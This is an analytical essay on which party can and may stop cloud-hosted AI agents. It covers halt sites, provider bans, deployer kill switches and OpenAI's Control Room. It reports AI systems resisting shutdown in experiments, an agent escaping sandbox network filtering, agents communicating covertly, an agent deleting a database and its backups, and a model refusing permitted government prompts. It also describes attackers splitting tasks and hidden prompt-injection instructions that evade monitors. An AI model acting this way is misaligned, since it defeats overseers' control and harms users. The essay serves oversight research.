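# Who should hold the stop button for cloud-hosted AI agents: the model provider, the deploying business or the end user

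## Who runs a cloud-hosted agent, and where it can be halted

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement. While a chatbot can explain an invoice, an agent can also pay it if it has the right tools, meaning access to things outside the model such as a web browser, a file system, an email account or a bank's payment service. In a cloud-hosted agent, the model runs on a company's remote servers, and often the rest of the system does too, so the person whose money or files are at stake can't stop it simply by unplugging a machine. Several firms each hold part of the power to stop such an agent, and which part each firm holds depends on how the agent works.

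### How an agent acts

At the centre of an agent sits a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It can't send an email or move money. What it can do is produce a structured request that names a tool and the details the tool needs. A separate piece of software, the agent program (developers often call it a "harness"), does the rest. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models. The two parts work in a loop:

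1. The program sends the model the task, along with a list of tools the model may call.
2. The model returns a request for one or more of those tools.
3. The program carries out the request. If the tool belongs to an outside account or service, the program gets in with a credential, meaning a password, key or token.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
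5. The model either requests another tool, which takes the loop back to step 3, or gives a final answer, which ends it.

OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, has the same five steps, with the code running "on the application side", meaning on the customer's machines.

For a few tools, such as web search and running code in an isolated environment (a "sandbox"), Anthropic carries out the request on its own servers. The model may go through several rounds of searching and reading before the customer's program gets any response, but control returns to that program once the model reaches a cap on the number of rounds. So a business that believes it runs its whole agent may have part of the loop running on Anthropic's servers, though Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes through the customer's own code.

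The split between model and program matters a great deal for stopping an agent. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. If the model learns of a coming shutdown and produces text meant to prevent it, that text has no effect until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so someone can revoke its credential, close the account it uses or cut its network connection, and those measures work whatever the model produces.

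That last claim holds only if the program can't reach the control. A program with permission to edit an off switch will disable it on request as readily as it will send an email. Perez recounts experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, the worst in up to 97% of runs. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown did not prevent this, and moving the instruction into the system prompt (standing instructions that take priority over the user's) made most models more likely to resist.

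These were artificial set-ups. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios that Perez also cites, models resisted shutdown in roughly 16% of cases, and this was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour. Still, it seems right to conclude that revoking a credential from outside gives control that asking the model to stop does not, because the model may not comply.

### Three parties, three arrangements

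An accounting firm might use an agent to pay invoices from a client's bank account. The client has authorised the firm to make payments and given it a credential for the account. The agent program runs on the firm's server. When an invoice arrives, the program sends its text to a model run by a second company, and the model returns a request to pay a supplier a certain sum. The program then uses the credential to submit a payment order to the bank, a third company. It passes the bank's confirmation back to the model, and the agent moves on to the next invoice. The company running the model never accesses the account. The bank sees only a payment order with a valid credential, so it may not know that an AI model is involved.

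The company that runs the model and answers the requests sent to it is the model provider. The accounting firm is the deployer, the business or public body that uses an agent in its work or offers it to customers. The baker is the end user: the person on whose behalf, or in whose accounts, the agent acts, even if she has never typed a word to it. (The EU's AI Act uses "provider" differently, for whoever puts the finished system on the market or into service under its own name, and that may be another firm entirely.)

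In all three common arrangements the model stays in the provider's cloud. What differs is who controls the agent program.

| Arrangement | Who controls the program | Who holds the credentials | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run | Model provider | Model provider stores them; the deployer registers them | Model provider |
| Business-run | Deployer | Deployer | Model provider |
| User-run | End user | End user | Model provider |

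The accounting firm's agent is business-run. A firm like this can write its own loop and pay only for access to the model, or it can build a ready-made loop into its own software. Anthropic sells a kit for the second option. The kit gives the business control over tools, permissions and cost limits, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

The firm could also have handed the whole job over to the provider. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a hosted service for businesses that would rather not build a loop or maintain machines for it. The business defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a similar service in which OpenAI runs the program and sends the tool calls to a sandbox. Both companies also let customers host the sandbox on their own infrastructure while the provider runs the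 loop.

In a provider-run agent, the business registers each end user's credentials once, in a vault, and refers to them by an identifier when it starts a piece of work, as Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains. When the model requests an outside tool, a separate go-between fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call, so the program that runs the agent's loop never receives it.

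Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier design in which the code that the model wrote ran in the same place as the credentials. An attacker who slipped instructions into text the model read only had to get the model to look for those credentials. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials into a vault for security, but someone could also use the vault to withdraw an agent's access without touching the model or the program.

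The simplest case is an agent run by the user, such as Claude Code, a programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it runs in a terminal on the user's own computer and can execute any command the user could type there. It acts with the user's access, and the user can press Escape to cancel whatever tool call is under way. Anthropic wrote this program and sells businesses a kit containing the same loop, so the arrangement depends on who runs the software rather than who wrote it.

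### Six places to halt an agent

A halt site is a point where someone can interrupt a running agent. Perez identifies six, none of which stops the agent completely: the model's output, the connections to tools, the server the program runs on, the servers the model runs on, those servers' processors, and the electricity supply.

The model provider can intervene in two places. It can stop the model from generating output, or it can stop the servers that run the model from responding. The distinction is thin because one firm controls both, and the two methods have much the same weakness. The agent gets no new instructions from the model, but its program keeps running at another company and may still carry out tool calls the model has already requested.

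Tool connections usually belong to the deployer, who can cut one and leave the rest, for example by removing the payment service while the agent can still read invoices. But this is a poor way to stop an agent, because a failed tool call goes back to the model as another result, and the model's next request may be a second attempt, a different tool or another route to the same end. Anthropic's hosted service makes good use of this behavior to recover from failures. The company explains that when a sandbox dies, the program reports the failure to the model as an error, and if the model requests a retry, a new sandbox can start up from a standard recipe.

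Revoking the credential stops an agent more reliably than dropping the connection, because retries also fail unless the program finds another credential for the same service. Perez names only the deployer as having control at this point, but the service can also refuse the credential. A bank, for example, can do so without asking anyone who runs the agent.

The deployer, or the cloud company that rents it the machine, can also shut down the server on which the program runs. This breaks the loop and is a fairly narrow measure, since the model remains available to everyone else. But the program can start again elsewhere, and in some systems it does so by design. Anthropic keeps the log of each agent's work apart from the program, so that after a crash a fresh copy can read the log and resume from the last event. If someone only killed the program, such a system would presumably recover as it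 would from a crash. A lasting halt would also require ending the session that the log belongs to.

Stopping an agent through hardware is blunter than stopping it through software. Perez assigns control of the processors to the chip maker or a regulator, but regulators currently have power mostly over purchases. Export controls determine who may acquire advanced chips but do not affect chips already in use. Researchers have proposed processors that work only while someone keeps renewing a licence key. These would stop unless someone acted, whereas current processors run until someone intervenes. No law among the forty AI-governance instruments Perez surveyed requires anything like this.

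The utility or the data centre controls the electricity. Cutting it is the closest equivalent to pulling the plug, but it's a bad tool for most purposes. It stops only the equipment at that site, can corrupt logs that investigators would need afterwards, and would shut down the services of any other customers who share the hardware. Like every other halt on the list, it can't undo a message or payment that has already gone out.

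Perez does not present the six sites as a complete list, and an incident in July 2026 revealed another. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared repository of software components. Someone could have interrupted them there.

The usual holders that Perez names best fit an agent run by the business. If the program runs in the provider's cloud instead, the provider controls the program's server and the credential vault as well as the model and its servers. The business can still send an interrupt command, which Anthropic includes in its hosted service, but the command works only if the provider's software acts on it. If the program runs on the end user's laptop, the user controls the laptop and most of the tool connections, and the provider controls only the model.

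### Being able to stop an agent, and being allowed to

These facts do not determine who is allowed to use the controls. Stop capacity is the technical ability to interrupt an agent at a halt site. Stop authority is the legal or contractual right to order an interruption or carry one out. On an escalator, anyone standing beside the red button has both in an emergency, because they are able to press it and allowed to do so.

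The capacity to stop an agent and the authority to do so can belong to different people. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger, who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stranger had the capacity to stop the agent but no authority to do it. The reverse is probably more common. A deployer can have a legal duty to suspend an agent but no way to reach the components that other firms run. Some people have neither capacity nor authority, such as the child in one of Perez's scenarios who has no account and is home alone when an agent lets a connected oven overheat.

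Perez concludes that, in general, developers, deployers and infrastructure operators can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it, and no single actor, public or private, has the authority to do so. Even at one site, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt, so they can achieve one only by acting together.

This looks right for the accounting firm's agent, but the technical claim seems too strong for an agent run entirely by the provider. A company that runs the model, the program and the sandbox, and keeps the credentials in its own vault, can stop the agent from starting anything new, even if it has no control over the bank's systems. Whether it has the right to do that to a customer's business is a separate question.

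One party can have the authority to stop an agent while another has the ability to do it, as long as the first can require the second to act. A regulator can order a company to use a control that the law requires the company to maintain. A contract can give one private firm a similar power over another, if the firms agree to the clause before the agent starts operating.

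## The case for the model provider

Of the three parties, the model provider comes closest to already having both the capacity and the authority to stop an agent. Its servers answer every request the agent program makes, and the agent cannot take its next step without an answer. The provider's contract with the customer allows it to stop answering.

The provider can stop an agent by blocking its requests to the model, wherever the agent's program runs. It can't close a terminal on someone's laptop, but it can cut off the coding assistant in that terminal, just as it can cut off an accounting firm's agent. It doesn't need the model's cooperation, because a model that receives no requests can't resist.

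The provider also has a wider view than anyone else. A bank sees one odd payment order, while the provider may see the same odd sequence of requests from fifty accounts. Because the program resends the conversation at each step, the provider also receives the history of a task as well as its latest action. That history matters when harm builds up slowly. Perez describes agents that gradually cross a line through small steps that look sensible, and cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Someone who can read the whole run has a chance to act before the violation occurs.

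Finally, the provider may be the only party both available and willing to stop the agent. The accounting firm's office could be closed for the weekend when its agent starts paying the wrong people, or the deployer could be the one causing the harm.

### A malicious deployer

Anthropic reported a case of this kind in November 2025. It had detected a spying campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had set up Claude Code to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded with a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

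Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them. Some of the bans may therefore have come as much as ten days after the first detection, which is slow for a system that could send several requests a second.

Still, it's hard to see who else could have stopped the attack. The attackers were both the deployer and the end user, so giving either role a stop button would have been useless. Each target could see only its own intrusion.

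The attackers got Claude to cooperate by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and posing as staff of a security firm running a defensive test. The same deception could get past a provider's monitor that checks one request at a time.

### Five ways to cut an agent off

A provider has several ways to stop an agent, and they vary widely in how many other people they affect.

| Control | Usual trigger | Who loses service | What the agent program receives | Can it switch to another model? |
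|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | The content of the request or answer | One conversation | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | Yes |
| Revoking an API key | A leaked or misused key | Everything that uses the key | An authentication error | Yes, with another working key |
| Suspending an account | A breach of the provider's rules, or a legal or security problem | Everyone on the account | An authentication or permission error | Only at another provider |
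| Ending a hosted run | A problem with that run | One run | Nothing, because the program itself stops | No; the business must start again elsewhere |
| Withdrawing a model | Retirement, a safety problem or a government order | Every customer using that model | An error stating that the model is unavailable | Yes, including to the same provider's other models |

The model may refuse a request in ordinary prose, which the program can't easily distinguish from any other answer. The provider can also run a classifier, separate software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. When one of Anthropic's classifiers cuts an answer short, the program can receive a technically successful response that lists "refusal" as the reason the output ended.

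Anthropic took a milder approach with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Perez, the company's classifiers diverted requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This may be enough to prevent a cyberattack, but it doesn't stop the agent, which continues with less skill.

A provider can stop an agent by revoking its API key, the credential that the agent program sends with each request to identify the account to bill. After that, the agent's next request fails with error 401, the web's standard code for failed authentication. Providers often revoke keys because of theft rather than misbehaviour. Both OpenAI and Anthropic may automatically disable a key that appears in public, for example in code posted online. Revocation works well for protecting honest customers but not for stopping dishonest ones, who can create a new key in a minute.

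**Suspending an account.** Suspension closes that loophole because every key on the account stops working at once and the customer can't make new ones. The provider mostly decides when to suspend, though some authorities have set their own triggers. Perez's survey includes a 2024 Chinese technical document that requires a service to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. California's AI Transparency Act gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a business that has altered a system so that it no longer labels its output as AI-made. Both rules give the provider the job of cutting someone off, but neither has much to do with dangerous agents.

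When a provider hosts an agent, it can permanently end the session and withhold the credentials stored in its vault. The business's own software can detect only that the run has ended. This is the most complete stop a provider has, and the business's other runs can continue.

Providers normally withdraw models as part of routine maintenance. Anthropic normally gives at least sixty days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests that name the model fail once it is retired. In an emergency, a provider may give almost no notice, as when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from every customer in June 2026 after a US government directive. The owner of a program that used the model may be able to get it working again by changing one line of code to name a different model.

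The last column of the table shows the biggest technical weakness in the provider's case. The agent program holds the conversation, the tools and the credentials, so it can send them all to another company's model and continue from the same point. This works only if a developer has already written the fallback and obtained a key from the second company. But businesses have a good reason to do that, because a fallback also keeps the agent running during a provider outage.

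The standard software kits from OpenAI and Anthropic retry automatically when a server is overloaded, but they pass an authentication error straight to the program, whose developer decides how it responds. If the program tries the next model on its list after any error, it will respond to a deliberate ban roughly as it would to a busy server, by switching models.

A persistent model makes this worse if it can influence the choice. OpenAI found that one of its long-running models kept trying when it hit the limits of its sandbox, including by looking for ways to act outside it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. A model can't do this once it has lost its connection. But if an agent is built on several models, another may still be running when a provider cuts off the first.

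### What the contracts promise

The provider's terms of business give it the right to use these controls. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms allowed it to suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believed that the customer was breaking its usage rules, that the service was at risk or under attack, or that the law prohibited it from supplying the customer. OpenAI's business terms from the same period similarly allowed suspension if the law required it, if there was a security risk or other credible risk of harm, or if the customer committed repeated or material violations.

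Both companies promised reasonable efforts to give notice, rather than a fixed notice period. Anthropic also promised to restore access once the customer had fixed the problem, if it could be fixed, but disclaimed liability for the customer's losses in the meantime. Both let customers appeal a ban through an online form.

These terms suit a provider that needs to act quickly, because it doesn't have to prove anything first. They're much worse for the accounting firm, which could lose its agent in the middle of a payment run and find out why afterwards. The baker isn't a party to the contract, so she can't use it to make the provider stop or restore an agent.

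### Control Room

The most impressive stop any provider has described isn't available to customers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and halting the work its models do. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's own account, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It covers work "across our research infrastructure", such as training runs, evaluations and data processing. OpenAI doesn't list customers' agents, such as one that handles an accounting firm's invoices.

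凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under training.
2. If it finds a problem, the monitoring system raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on how serious the risk is.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends that job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
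4. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

A job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after it loses permission, because the system saves time by reusing recent permission checks stored in a cache until they expire. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the model servers reject all the requests it governs until it recovers, so an agent can't defeat it by disabling it. But failing closed would be much more disruptive outside research. If a provider put its customers' agents behind such a switch, a fault in the switch would halt all of them at once.

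According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised design that already has its own means of taking down deployments and responding to emergencies. That seems plausible, since an API key also works by checking permission before each answer. But OpenAI has given the 35-second figure only for its research jobs, so it doesn't show how long the company needs to stop a customer's agent.

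The figure also leaves out the time it takes to decide. On 20 September 2026, seven weeks before the announcement, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the network filtering of its training sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

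In this case, OpenAI owned the model, the program and the sandbox, and its monitoring worked, yet the agent still ran for hours. A faster switch would fix only part of this. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must now pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This seems to me a more important change than the 35 seconds, because an unresolved alarm now leads to a pause. Even so, a job could presumably run for half an hour before the 35 seconds begin.

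### What the provider can't see

Each job in Control Room has an identifier. OpenAI's own staff know what the job is for, but a provider knows far less about a customer's agent.

Suppose the accounting firm uses one API key for its invoice agent, its tax research tool and the assistant that answers clients' emails, so that all three look like one customer to the provider. If the invoice agent goes wrong and the provider revokes the key, the other two stop as well, along with the invoice agents of every other client. The firm can prevent this by giving each agent its own key. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also accept an optional identifier for the end user with each request, which could help a provider single out one person's agent. But these measures help the provider stop a single agent only if the customer has set them up in advance.

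It is harder for the provider to judge the purpose of an agent's action. When an agent handles a bakery's flour invoice, the provider receives the text of the invoice and the model's request to pay it. It doesn't know whether the bakery ordered the flour, whether the supplier has changed its bank details, or whether someone has already approved the payment by phone. Similarly, a request to scan a network for weaknesses might come from an attacker or from the network's owner. In general, a provider is well placed to recognise activity that is harmful whoever does it, but not an ordinary action that a particular user didn't want.

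The model provider can't see some traffic at all. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their requests, which makes patterns that span weeks harder to find. Others buy the model through a cloud company that runs it on its own servers, so the model provider may have neither the logs nor the ability to cut off access.

A provider can also miss attacks in the data it does receive. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on forty specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials. The system missed the same twenty attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI took four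 days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, by Perez's account. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which is encouraging, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

### The provider's own interest

A provider earns money from each request it answers, so suspending an agent costs it revenue and perhaps a customer. It also has reasons to act, since a harmful agent can lead to lawsuits, attention from regulators and bad publicity. The worry is that it may hesitate when the evidence is weak and the account is large.

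Providers have been willing to stop their own research at some expense. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused a long-running model that its staff were already using, after monitoring revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. It later restored limited access. The next month it paused some training for two weeks. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI expected its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. After the September incident, it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

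But work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. This is not a serious fault, since the danger had arisen in research, but it makes these pauses weak evidence of how a provider would treat a profitable customer whose agent might be causing harm. Outsiders also may not hear about such decisions. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back one training run in February 2026 and froze part of its training in April, and disclosed neither until August.

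### A power, but no commitment to use it

If the provider holds the stop button, other people need to know when it will press it. The leading developers' safety frameworks set out what they'll do as their models become more dangerous, but Perez compared these frameworks in October 2026 and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, commits the company in some circumstances to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Whether it does so depends partly on what competitors are doing.
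- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, has one response to a risk that remains unacceptable after safeguards, which is to withhold deployment. The company makes that judgment before release.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 of April 2025, commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a model that might work against its developers, the framework relies on containment, such as restricted permissions.

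OpenAI's document is the oldest of the three, and the company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Perez's October comparison still used version 2.

Even a promise to halt development can mean less than it seems. In August, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated environments, but development continued. This may well be consistent with the framework's wording, but a reader who saw only the words "halt further development" would probably have expected development to stop.

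Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an older and more general document from 2022, goes somewhat further. It tells developers to make sure the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it, and to describe how to roll it back and how long that takes. Perez points out that the standard assumes a system can be interrupted but doesn't require anyone to build that ability.

There is evidence that the companies can and will stop a running model. They ban accounts under their ordinary terms, and OpenAI built Control Room although its published framework didn't call for it. But the contracts only allow the provider to suspend a customer, and the frameworks don't require it to. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to maintain the capacity to stop a model.

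The closest thing to a commitment is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that doesn't find a model's systemic risks acceptable will restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, even if it is already in use. But the signatory judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and the measure concerns society-wide dangers, so it gives the provider no reason to act when one agent is paying the wrong supplier from a baker's account.

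## The case for the business that deploys the agent

When an accounting firm's agent handles a flour invoice for a bakery, the model provider can't tell from the invoice whether anyone ordered the flour. The firm can find out, because it gave the agent the task and can check the bakery's past payments or call the supplier. Apart from the baker, nobody is better placed to tell a wrong payment from one that only looks unusual.

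The firm also chose to give an agent access to the baker's account, and it seems natural that whoever grants access should be able to revoke it. If money goes missing, the baker will call the firm, since she may not know which model provider it uses.

The best argument for giving the deploying business the stop button is that it can stop an agent more precisely than the provider can. If the provider revokes the API key to stop an invoice agent, it may also disable the business's other tools, whereas the business can hold a single payment and leave everything else running. A clerk can do this on suspicion alone, because if she's mistaken, the supplier is only paid an hour late.

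All this applies best when the business runs the agent itself. If the provider runs it, the business depends on the provider's software to interrupt the agent, although the business can still ask the bank to cancel the credential.

### Pausing a run and withdrawing an identity

Suppose the clerk sees that the agent is about to pay the flour supplier through a bank account that nobody at the firm recognises. Her mildest option is to cancel or pause that run. TechTarget, a technology publication, calls the pause a "session quarantine". It suspends one task or queue of transactions without crashing the agent or anything that depends on it, and staff can resume the work once they have fixed the problem. If they can't fix it, they may be able to restore the affected files or database records to an earlier state, but that won't reverse a payment the bank has already made.

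A pause is enough if the fault lies in one invoice. But if a fraudster has hidden instructions in the invoice's text and sent the same text to the firm's other clients, the firm will want to take away the agent's access altogether.

Many companies manage their employees' logins through a specialist such as Okta, which sells a similar service for AI agents. The agent gets an identity of its own, and the agent program uses it to obtain tokens, which here are temporary credentials that the program presents to other services. Okta describes a "kill switch" for these agents, but it isn't a single switch. An administrator has to do three things by hand:

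1. Disable the agent record, which is the agent's entry in Okta's system.
2. Disable the linked application, the software registration that goes with that entry.
3. Disable the associated authorization server, which issues the tokens.

After that, the agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has work until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Someone who completes only the three steps may therefore leave the agent working until its last token expires. Revoking the tokens is a fourth step, and probably the most urgent one for an agent that is making payments.

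Disabling the authorization server can also affect more than one agent. If the firm's tax tool gets its tokens from the same server, it will presumably lose access too. The firm can avoid this by giving the invoice agent its own server, but, as with separate API keys, it has to do so before anything goes wrong. So how precisely the deployer can stop one agent depends partly on how well it has separated its systems.

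The procedure also depends on somebody noticing a problem because, according to Okta, neither a policy violation nor strange behaviour starts it automatically. Customers who want a near-real-time response have to set up alerts in a separate monitoring system and keep a written plan for staff to follow. Okta intends to add automatic triggers but hasn't released any.

Okta's steps may be far too slow. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts a story that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, told a conference in May 2026. After running into a credential error, an agent took nine seconds to delete a company's live database, with its customer records and reservations, and then every backup. Nobody could have completed Okta's steps in that time, even if they had been watching the screen.

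The incident gives little support to a manual stop, but it supports the case for the deployer fairly well. The business that grants an agent's credentials can decide beforehand what they give access to, and an agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, however fast it acts. Businesses can also set up what TechTarget calls circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when it crosses a limit such as a spending cap. The accounting firm could have the program hold any payment to a bank account it hasn't used before. This would catch the flour fraud without a clerk, but only if someone at the firm had already thought of that kind of fraud.

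### Blocking the model at a gateway

The firm can also cut the agent off from its model without asking the provider or interrupting service to the provider's other customers. To do this it needs an AI gateway, which relays requests and answers between the agent and the model. On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released a kill switch that works through such a gateway. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), security staff can block an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's own gateway or another company's, as long as the agent is connected to it.

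If the firm sends every request through its gateway, it can block all the models at once, so the program can't switch to another company's model as it could after a ban by one provider.

This works only if the agent program has no other route to a model. A program with a working API key and an open internet connection can skip the gateway and call a provider directly. The firm therefore has to block direct calls, for example by keeping the provider's keys in the gateway and out of the program. Even then, as with a provider's ban, the program may carry out whatever the model last requested.

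CrowdStrike's product could do less at launch than its press release suggests. The release, which Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes at length, describes a defender who can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. But EconoTimes reported at the launch that the control then available acted only on the route to the model. CrowdStrike said that it would soon be able to shut down an agent on the computer where it runs, but gave no date. It was still developing the controls for cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers.

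On its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) more modestly presented quick control over model access as a foundation for containing agents more fully later. The gateway hadn't yet reached beta testing when the company introduced the product it belongs to on 1 September, according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026).

If none of this is enough, the firm can shut down the server. In TechTarget's version, the "hard stop", the firm cuts the server's network connections, ends the running program and revokes the agent's keys, and sometimes those of associated agents. TechTarget advises against doing this for minor faults. It's probably the right choice when an agent is sending several clients' money to strangers, and the firm can sort out the half-finished work afterwards.

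### Does the button work?

ServiceNow makes the boldest claim of these vendors. It says its AI Control Tower can pause, redirect or stop any agent in a business in a single action. Lichtenberg describes the company's president, Amit Zavery, demonstrating this on stage. A simulated alert warned of a hidden instruction that told an agent to ignore the pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and keep the change out of the logs. When Zavery pressed one button, the software revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions in every system it had touched and opened a security incident.

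ServiceNow was demonstrating its own product against an attack it had made up. The software already had the agent on its list, and the alert had already gone off. In a real company, someone in marketing may have set up an agent that the security team has never heard of, and an administrator can't disable an agent without knowing that it exists. ServiceNow claims that its product finds every agent automatically, but that would be much harder to demonstrate on stage than the button.

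Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik made a similar point about CrowdStrike's switch, according to a CSO Online article quoted on Slashdot. Kaushik expects the switch's usefulness to depend on how quickly someone detects the abnormal behaviour, which parts of the business it covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security system itself.

A business can learn more by testing its own agents than by watching a vendor's. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills while an agent is in use, covering different kinds of failure, to measure the response time and check that the agent's credentials stop working. The accounting firm could run these drills in an afternoon and learn, among other things, whether the invoice agent's old tokens still give access to the bank account after the administrator has shut the agent down.

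TechTarget also suggests designing the switch so that the agent locks itself or drops to a limited mode if it loses contact with the switch. OpenAI's Control Room fails in a similar way, but a fault in the accounting firm's switch would halt only its own agents, so a deployer can reasonably be stricter than a provider.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some businesses worry instead that their supplier will stop an agent they want to keep running. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over roughly this concern.

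The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on the use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company at a meeting that the Department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain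 risk.

The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could shut down a model that the Pentagon was already using. The Department claimed that the company might do so at any time because of its "ideological" views on AI safety, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. In a filing that Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could neither see what a model was doing nor shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company added that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them.

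Anthropic won in California on the narrow question of whether it had backdoor access. The government had backed away from that claim by the time of the ruling on 27 August, and the court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". According to the order, the government's version differs from the one that businesses buy. Commercial Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't change what the model does. The bans on autonomous weapons and surveillance were contract terms with no technical means of enforcement.

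The California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute. But the Department had also designated the company under another statute. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that a win against one designation therefore doesn't remove the other.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld this other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority was less concerned with a remote switch than with the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude beforehand, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way had also left the Department unsure whether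 the model would perform when needed. The majority thought this amply supported a finding of risk. It rejected the retaliation claim on the ground that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

The record in California includes one example of such refusals, from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested malice. The episode would still, understandably, worry a military customer. A refusal that Anthropic trained into a model months earlier is an unusual kind of stop, because nobody decides to use it at the time and the customer can't override it on the spot.

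On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the September ruling stood.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Thayer filed a brief on the government's side, but the point seems fair, and it applies more strongly to an ordinary business than to the Pentagon, because Anthropic can cut off the accounting firm's agent but couldn't switch off Claude Gov. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 showed how little warning the firm might get.

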